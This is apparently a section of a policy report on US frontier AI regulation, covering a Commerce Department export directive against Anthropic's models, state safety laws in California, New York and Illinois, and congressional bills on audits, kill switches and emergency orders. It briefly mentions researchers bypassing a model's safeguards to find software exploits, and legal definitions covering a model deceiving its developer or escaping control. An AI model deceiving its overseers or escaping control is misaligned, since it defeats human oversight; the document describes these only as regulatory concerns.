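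The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence users, which applies to particular countries such as China and Russia. The directive also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill then pending in Congress would have given the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none.

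The facts were also disputed. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

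The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed listed organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 but kept the controls on Fable 5, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew all the June 12 controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had sued to have the directive set aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The withdrawal left little for a court to set aside and did not settle whether the department has the power it used.

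In return, Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

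This is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer's safety promises coming to carry a legal sanction without a new statute. But the resulting duty is poorly defined. Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms are undisclosed and the letter includes no criteria for reimposing controls and no right to a hearing or appeal. The duty also applies only to Anthropic, so a competitor could neglect all three tasks without breaking any commitment in the letter.

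### Does a release now need federal approval?

Some commentators think the "voluntary" label has become misleading. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime", and Conner used a similar phrase in his title. Lawyers at the firm Spencer Fane regard the voluntary framework as coercive in practice.

The documents partly support them. The disclaimer about licensing in Order 14409 applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a license requirement ten days later without contradicting the order's text. Lutnick said afterwards that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.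 At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained mildly about the process.

However, no published document makes federal approval a condition of release. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the directive arrived, so Anthropic had not needed a license to launch it. Anthropic received the directive even though, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government had helped to red-team the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The directive formally restricted access by foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. OpenAI received a request, which it could in principle have refused.

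So the claim overstates the law, though it is closer to the truth for a handful of American companies whose closed models have exceptional cyber capabilities. These companies have good reason to get the government's agreement first, because the Commerce Department has shown what it may do if it objects. The framework is unpublished, so nobody outside the briefings can rule out that it contains firmer terms.

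Anthropic does not oppose a federal power to block unsafe releases, but it wants a statute to create that power, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Conditions in government purchasing

The government can also bind a company by buying from it. An agency writes a safety practice into a contract, and a company that wants the work accepts it. Breaking the promise is then a breach of contract. A contractor that knowingly conceals the breach while billing the government may also face a fraud claim under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

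*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how a voluntary cybersecurity standard became binding on federal agencies. A 2013 executive order led the standards agency NIST to publish a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. Two years later, officials reorganized the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions. In 2017, a new order and a budget office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, and those that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Procurement rules extended the framework to government contractors. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, then gave companies that follow such standards a defense against lawsuits over data breaches. The framework is still voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure.

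Liu contrasts this with the Obama administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. The government was not a significant customer of Facebook and had no funding to withhold from Google, so the principles needed a statute. The administration drafted one in 2015, but no member of Congress sponsored it.

She thinks AI is closer to the cybersecurity case, because the government buys a lot of AI and its approval helps companies sell elsewhere. That is plausible, but a developer could accept strict terms for the version it sells to an agency and leave its public version unchanged. A purchasing condition affects the public version only if it covers the company's general practices, such as how it secures model weights or tests all its frontier models.

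One possible starting point is a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, which directs the national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. This language does not by itself bind suppliers, so contracting officers would have to turn it into specific contract terms. A later president could drop the policy, but contracts already signed would normally keep their terms until they ended or the parties changed them.

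### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused them harm. Courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what similar companies do, so a voluntary practice can acquire legal weight, as Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. If experts support a precaution and it becomes common in the industry, a company that skips it is easier to portray as careless, even if it never signed a pledge.

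Suppose most frontier developers test whether their models can build self-spreading malware, but one does not, and its model produces a worm that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital sues, it can present the competitors' tests as evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done. It must also show that such a test would probably have found the problem and that the developer would then have prevented the damage. This may be harder to prove, particularly if the developer only failed to publish a document.

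Common practice is evidence of what reasonable care requires, but it is not conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though tugs did not yet generally carry them. An AI developer could likewise be held liable even if it did what other developers did. A company's own pledge is usually weaker evidence than an industry-wide practice, because it may promise more than reasonable care requires. Courts also have reason not to treat every internal policy as a legal minimum, because companies would respond by promising less.

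The main drawback is timing, because a court can award damages only after somebody has suffered harm. Wildeford gives the example of a dam collapse that killed 78 people in 1911 and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. He worries that a severe enough AI accident would leave no chance to learn this way.

### False safety claims

Deception law can apply before anyone is hurt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and investors can sue over some false statements under securities law.

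A safety claim is easier to challenge as deceptive if it is specific enough to be proven false, such as "We tested this model for biological risks before release" rather than "We take safety seriously." A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company can sincerely make a promise and later change its mind. A developer that openly weakens its safety framework has probably not deceived anyone, but one that keeps advertising a framework it has stopped following may well have.

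The FTC has long used this approach on privacy promises. It accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it, and in 2012 the company accepted an order that restricted its conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. The original case brought little in direct penalties, but it produced an order that the FTC could later enforce with a large one.

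It is not clear whether any court has yet ruled in either of these ways on frontier safety. Wildeford argues from general principles and cites no judgment against a developer for falling short of a safety pledge. The better-known rulings on AI and negligence concern harm to individual users. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a negligence claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed after a teenager's suicide. The ruling did not decide whether the company was negligent, and no frontier safety commitment was at issue. Lawsuits that rely on a frontier AI statute differ because the legislature has already defined the duty.

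### Speed, scope and durability

| Route | Speed | Scope | What becomes enforceable | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order backed by an older statute (14110) | About three months from pledge to order | Developers above a compute threshold | A duty to report | A president revokes the order, or the statute lapses |
| Order inviting cooperation (14409) | 60 days to design the framework | Developers who choose to take part | Nothing against a developer | A president revokes it, or companies stop taking part |
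| CAISI testing agreement | As fast as both sides can agree | Five developers | No known power over releases | Either side seeks new terms or withdraws |
| Export directive | Hours | The models and company named in a letter | A license requirement, with criminal penalties | The Commerce Department withdraws it, or a court overturns it |
| Purchasing condition | About four years in the cybersecurity case | Companies that sell to the government | Contract terms | The contract ends, or the government changes its policy |
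| Negligence | Often years, and only after harm | Any developer whose carelessness injures someone | Damages | A legislature limits liability, or industry practice changes |
| Deception | Months or years | Any company that makes a specific false claim | An order, then penalties for breaking it | The company stops making the claim, though past claims can still count |

The export directive was the fastest route, but it depended almost entirely on the judgment of one cabinet department, which ended it as abruptly as it had begun. Purchasing and negligence law work much more slowly, but no single official can end them quickly.

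None of the seven reliably enforces the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds. Order 14110 would have required companies to report a bad test result to the government, but it would not have stopped the release. An export directive can stop a release, but only if officials learn of the danger and find a legal ground that fits. A court in a negligence case would usually consider the threshold after the damage. A company worried about deception claims can say less about where its thresholds are.

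## How US states turned company practice into law

In September 2025, California enacted the first US statute requiring AI companies to publish safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois followed within ten months. All three laws descend from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 but that never became law. Most of the requirements that carried over from one text to the next were things leading developers had already promised to do or were already doing. The main exception is Illinois's requirement that the largest developers hire outside auditors.

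### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million, along with some models fine-tuned from them. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, set up cybersecurity protections and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model. Critics called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers can't shut down copies that others have downloaded, but the final text applied the duty only to copies the developer still controlled.

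The bill would also have required companies that rented out large computing clusters to check who their customers were, as banks do. Developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. The legislators who negotiated the EU's AI Act never considered a shutdown duty or duties on computing providers.

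Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His best-known objection was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he asked for rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

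To get that evidence, he commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts. In March 2025 the group sent a draft to outside reviewers, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and in June it published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report presented transparency as a way to learn more about the risks. It also supported testing by outside experts and legal protection for whistleblowers.

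The report shaped California's next bill, but Newsom's complaint about small models had little effect on it. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold as the bill he vetoed, and its main duties apply only to companies that also pass a revenue test. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below the threshold, though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. The two bills differ mainly in what a covered company has to do, which suggests the duties mattered more to the outcome than the veto message implied.

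### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, also by Wiener, has two tiers of requirements. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions. A frontier developer that exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model.

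In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the threshold, all from OpenAI and xAI, according to CSIS. That is probably an undercount, because developers rarely disclose how much computation they used.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 deaths, so some of the late changes made the bill stricter.

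Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, covering only death, bodily injury, catastrophic harm that has already happened, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company does not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody has been hurt. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that earlier drafts set a lower threshold for reporting, and that governments may find it harder to deal with future harms if they hear about fewer incidents.

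The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. These employees can report a substantial danger to state or federal authorities without retaliation, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far less than SB 1047 would have allowed. For a model that used $500 million of computing, the maximum under SB 1047 would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

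### Which duties were new

Much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow", according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The clearest examples are the framework, which the Seoul signatories had promised in 2024, and the report on each new model. Leading developers already published system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. Under the Illinois law, which has the same reporting duty, a system card containing the required information is enough, so a company with thorough system cards has little more to write.

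However, a company may claim to follow a practice without following it. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it protects its unreleased model weights. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence on this from most White House signatories, including Meta. The law makes companies like these publish a promise about a practice they had kept private or perhaps did not have.

Incident reporting departed more from company practice. CSIS found it in most of the bills it compared, but the voluntary schemes did not regularly include it. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks of their internal models, which goes beyond what most had promised. A company can now be penalized for breaking its own framework, when before 2026 it mainly risked embarrassment.

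### New York trims its own bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had settled on its final text. The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, kept more of SB 1047 than California did. Their bill barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047's percentages would give for a model with a computing cost of $100 million.

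In other ways this version was weaker than SB 53. It no longer had the whistleblower protections that the sponsors had included at first, and it did not require a public report on each new model. It also defined harm more narrowly, counting only harm that was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating chapter amendments, which are changes a New York governor agrees with the legislature when signing a bill. The amendments brought the act close to SB 53. They removed the ban on deploying high-risk models and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. The June text covered companies that spent more than $100 million on computing, but the final text uses California's $500 million revenue test. Legislators also dropped a clause on distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs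 of larger ones. CSIS thinks the clause was a response to DeepSeek's cheap R1 model.

The final act kept the 72-hour deadline. It also added some duties, including public reports on new models and a disclosure statement that large developers must renew every two years, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

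Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that SB 53 might help supporters of the New York bill, who could argue that their state should at least match California. New York did match California, mostly by weakening its bill.

### Illinois moves quickly

Illinois legislators took only 16 days to pass SB 315, an AI safety bill. They announced the bill, sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen, on May 13, 2026, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The Senate passed it on May 21 after four floor amendments, and the General Assembly gave final approval on May 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins date the signing to July 7,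 but Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker signed the bill on a Monday, which was July 6.

Industry lobbying partly explains the speed. Schweikert reports that legislators modeled the bill on the California and New York laws at the urging of lobbyists who wanted a "de facto" national standard. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that the three laws look intentionally coordinated.

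The Illinois act's thresholds and required framework contents are nearly identical to California's, while its incident-reporting deadlines and maximum penalties match New York's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large developers must start filing disclosure statements and the whistleblower protections begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties start a year later, on January 1, 2028. The delay matters little for the framework, since the same companies must already publish one under California's SB 53.

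The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents but, oddly, penalizes only large developers for failing to do so. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold would face no penalty for not reporting.

The table compares the texts that legislatures passed after the veto with SB 1047.

| Provision | SB 53, California | RAISE, June 2025 text | RAISE, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
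|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Ability to shut a model down fully, before training starts | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| No release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Annual independent audit | Dropped | Dropped, probably before the vote | Dropped | Kept |
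| Incident reports within 72 hours | Weakened, to 15 days | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection, contractors included | Weakened, to staff who handle safety risks | Dropped | Dropped | Weakened, as in California |
| Penalties of 10% and then 30% of computing cost | Weakened, to $1 million | Weakened, to $10 million and then $30 million | Weakened, to $1 million and then $3 million | Weakened, to $1 million and then $3 million |
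| Public report on each new model (not in SB 1047) | Added | Absent | Added | Added |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state (not in SB 1047) | Absent | Absent | Added | Added |

### The argument over outside auditors

"Third-party evaluation" can mean a compliance audit, in which an outsider checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require, or a model evaluation, in which an outsider investigates how dangerous the model is. If a company's framework calls for one easy test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the company can pass an audit by running that test properly, but an evaluator could conclude that the test was too easy to reveal anything.

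SB 1047 required compliance audits, but Wiener left them out when he reintroduced his proposals in SB 53. In July 2025, a month after the California report had supported outside evaluation, he expanded the bill to require large developers to retain an outside auditor. Legislators removed that requirement before final passage, leaving only the duty to disclose any use of outside evaluators.

In New York, the first version of the RAISE Act also required an audit, which met fierce opposition and does not appear in the signed text. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the June 2025 text with SB 53, which has no audit requirement, and did not list an audit among the differences, so the sponsors had probably removed theirs before the vote.

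Illinois lawmakers added the audit requirement late and kept it. Edly-Allen had introduced a similar bill in February, but its official synopsis, in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), does not mention audits. A House bill by Representative Daniel Didech did include them, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, and by May they were in SB 315. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, while the trade group Chamber of Progress called the audit rules "all liability and no standards".

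The bill's supporters still wanted changes. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and an AI safety group. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit had to include and how a company could protect its secrets. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens could not sue.

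Under the final text, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the published documents, but can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

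The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but as Chamber of Progress points out, frontier AI safety has few of either so far. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of auditors, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and many AI safety researchers have never done a formal audit. CSIS worries that penalties on evaluators could discourage independent researchers from doing this work. The enacted Illinois text largely avoids that problem, because its penalties for a missing audit apply only to the developer.

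Illinois also protected its audit requirement from weaker federal rules. A developer can satisfy the act by complying with an equivalent federal law or guidance document, but only if that law or document also requires independent audits. This clause would not protect the requirement if Congress preempted the state law outright.

### The Michigan and Massachusetts bills

Michigan's HB 4668, sponsored by a Republican, would require a safety framework and third-party audits. It would cover developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for their models over a year, including more than $5 million on the model in question. It is the most lenient of the state bills on incidents, because developers could decide whether and how to report them. The bill was in a House committee in October 2025, and CSIS described it as "not close to final approval" in mid-2026. The state's two-year legislative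 session ends at the end of 2026, so the bill will lapse unless legislators pass it this month.

Massachusetts has come closer to passing a bill, and the bill is now much stricter. Senator Barry Finegold's proposal began as a disclosure bill similar to SB 53. It went to the Senate's budget committee in October 2025, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025). In July 2026, senators attached AI rules to a $575 million economic development package, which they passed on July 24, as the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported.

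An amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require large developers to undergo both kinds of outside check: a compliance audit every year, much as in Illinois, and an evaluation of their models at least every 120 days. These developers would also have to publish a report on their models' catastrophic risks at least every 180 days. The outside evaluators would get access to a developer's most capable models, assess each type of catastrophic risk, and examine whether the models' ability to automate AI research makes those risks worse. They would also review the developer's risk report, say whether they disagree with it, and publish their findings.

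These rules have split the companies that supported the Illinois law. Anthropic backs them, while OpenAI and Google oppose them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together, as Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. OpenAI warns that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks that worry legislators.

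The amendment does not require a company to finish an evaluation before it releases a model, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Any delay would come from staff time spent on the reviews, or from a company's reluctance to release a model that outsiders had just criticized. Both are plausible, especially with a review every four months, but they would be much less restrictive than a licensing system.

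The bill may not become law anyway. The House passed its own version of the package by 148 votes to 2 on July 8, without any rules on frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a common text since July 30, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). On December 3, the House's budget chair said legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation. The session ends on January 5, 2027, and unfinished bills will not carry over. If the package passes with the AI rules intact, it will still need approval from Governor Maura Healey, whose own proposal did not include them.

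### Do only bills that match industry practice pass?

CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. The evidence for this is reasonably good. No enacted state law requires a full shutdown capability, regulates computing providers or bars the release of a dangerous model. Legislators who proposed these measures lost the vote, negotiated them away or had their bill vetoed by the governor.

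But the stricter bills got further than "failed to gain traction" suggests. SB 1047 passed both houses in California, and the RAISE Act passed both houses in New York with its deployment ban and higher penalties. Both bills contained duties that went well beyond what companies were doing, and in each case the governor stopped those duties. SB 53, by contrast, lost its audit requirement in the legislature. With only three enacted laws, it's hard to say whether industry practice really limits what states will enact or whether two governors happened to be cautious.

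Illinois is a clearer problem for the claim because annual compliance audits by an independent firm were not standard practice when the state required them. Legislators in two other states had dropped them within the previous year or so. The Illinois law is better described as matching what the leading developers were willing to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and they got a compliance audit instead of a test of their models, with a year's delay. Opposition from an industry trade group did not stop the bill.

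Companies also change their practices before a law takes effect. The six companies that signed the September 2026 accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If they do, auditing will be common among the largest developers a year before Illinois requires it. Illinois will then seem to have copied industry practice, although its legislators passed the law first.

Massachusetts would be a harder test, since two of the largest developers oppose the evaluations outright. If the rules become law, then state law isn't limited to what leading companies are willing to do either. Failure would be weaker evidence, because the package could collapse over unrelated disagreements about taxes or housing.

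### A weak standard or a floor

Laws that codify existing practice keep its weaknesses. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as the "minimum common denominator". It cites the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, gave the best of them 34%. If legislators treat practice at that level as sufficient, companies may feel little pressure to improve.

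There is also some evidence that an early law holds back later ones. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect" from SB 53, because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like SB 53 once California had settled its text. New York's penalty cuts fit that explanation well.

Defenders answer that a published framework is more useful once a company can't quietly abandon it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments, and that it is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Requiring every company to publish also protects a careful one from competitors that would save money by publishing nothing.

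SB 53 is much better at stopping a large developer from dropping its safety framework than from weakening it. The developer can't withdraw the framework, leave out a required topic or ignore the framework while claiming to follow it. It can still lower its standards openly, because no official can reject a revised framework for being too weak.

So far, these laws have not frozen the standard everywhere, as some had feared. Illinois added audits less than a year after California dropped them, and both Illinois and New York require faster incident reports than California does. Companies' positions have also shifted. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts legislators to oppose the new evaluations and suggested a requirement like the Illinois audit instead. A year earlier, industry opposition had helped keep that kind of audit out of the California and New York laws.

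## The AI safety bills in the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made half a dozen serious proposals on frontier AI, and neither chamber had passed any. The proposals have quickly become much stricter. A draft that two House members released in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and imposed federal reporting and audit duties. The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published draft text on December 2, would place government testers inside AI companies and leave stronger state laws in force.

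### Mandatory testing and a kill switch

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the oldest of the live proposals. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced it in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, and developers would have to submit any model above a compute threshold for testing before putting it on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would turn the voluntary tests that CAISI runs for five developers into a legal duty, though under a different department. Officials would learn how dangerous a model was before its release, but the testing requirement alone wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a model that tested badly.

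In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). This requirement takes up an idea from California's SB 1047 that no enacted state law includes.

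### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, with two more members from each party. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* lists the draft's reporting duties for frontier developers, mandatory third-party audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties. In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years.

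Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* says many observers expected it to die in committee or on the House floor, because parts of the industry and various members of Congress, including leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, opposed it. The sponsors could not advance it on their own. Both sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, but neither has a leadership role there, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

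Seven weeks later, the same six members introduced a replacement, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925. It partly won over the critics. Capitol Releases reproduced endorsements of the bill, including one from a supporter who acknowledged having had concerns about the June draft and called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the bill's three tiers of developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer enters the second tier if, over the past three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must then publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the Commerce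 Department. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Companies in that tier must also pay for continuing assessment by an outside verifier.

The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that California's SB 53 misses. A lab that had spent $1.5 billion over three years and earned $60 million would be a large developer under the Act, but it would fall far short of SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million in a single year.

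In several other respects, the July bill follows SB 53 but corrects its weaknesses. Developers would have to report the theft of model weights even if nobody had been hurt. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas no California official can reject a framework for being too weak. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that went 30 days without a required framework could owe $30 million.

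The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Under Secretary raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

### Verifiers and the test of acceptable risk

The most original part of the July bill is its system of independent verification organizations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. These verifiers would check whether a company followed its own framework, as an Illinois-style auditor does, and would also judge whether the framework is good enough. They would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

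The bill defines "good enough" by weighing costs and benefits. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The bill does not prescribe a formula, but the simplest reading is

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens

For example, a verifier might expect a model to produce $40 billion in benefits and estimate a 1% chance that it causes a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is $50 billion, and the model fails. This standard allows more danger from a more useful model, which is defensible in principle, but a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is a lot to accept. The standard also depends on a probability that nobody currently knows how to estimate well, so two honest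 verifiers could differ by a factor of ten and reach opposite conclusions.

The bill also leaves unclear what happens after a bad assessment. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to the recommended fixes, the verifier has seven days to say whether that response is adequate, and the company must report the outcome to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original assessment. The bill penalizes a company that refuses access or misleads the government in that report, but it has no general penalty for running a model whose precautions the verifier considers inadequate. Unless the department's later rules required corrective action, a company could admit that it had no plans to fix a problem and face only bad publicity.

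Verifiers would have some reason to be strict. A verifier could lose its license if a model it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct. That immunity should ease the shortage of auditors that worried lawyers in Illinois, though it also removes one of the usual penalties for careless work.

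### Emergency orders

A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use with or without a referral. The first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a willful breach would be a crime.

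The rest of the procedure seems to respond to June's export directive against Anthropic. The Secretary would have to state the basis for an order and the conditions for ending it. The company could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the company could go to court.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but it might still use them for others, such as keeping a model away from a foreign military, which was one of the grounds it cited in June. A determined official could therefore probably avoid the limit by citing a different reason.

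### Three stricter texts in two weeks

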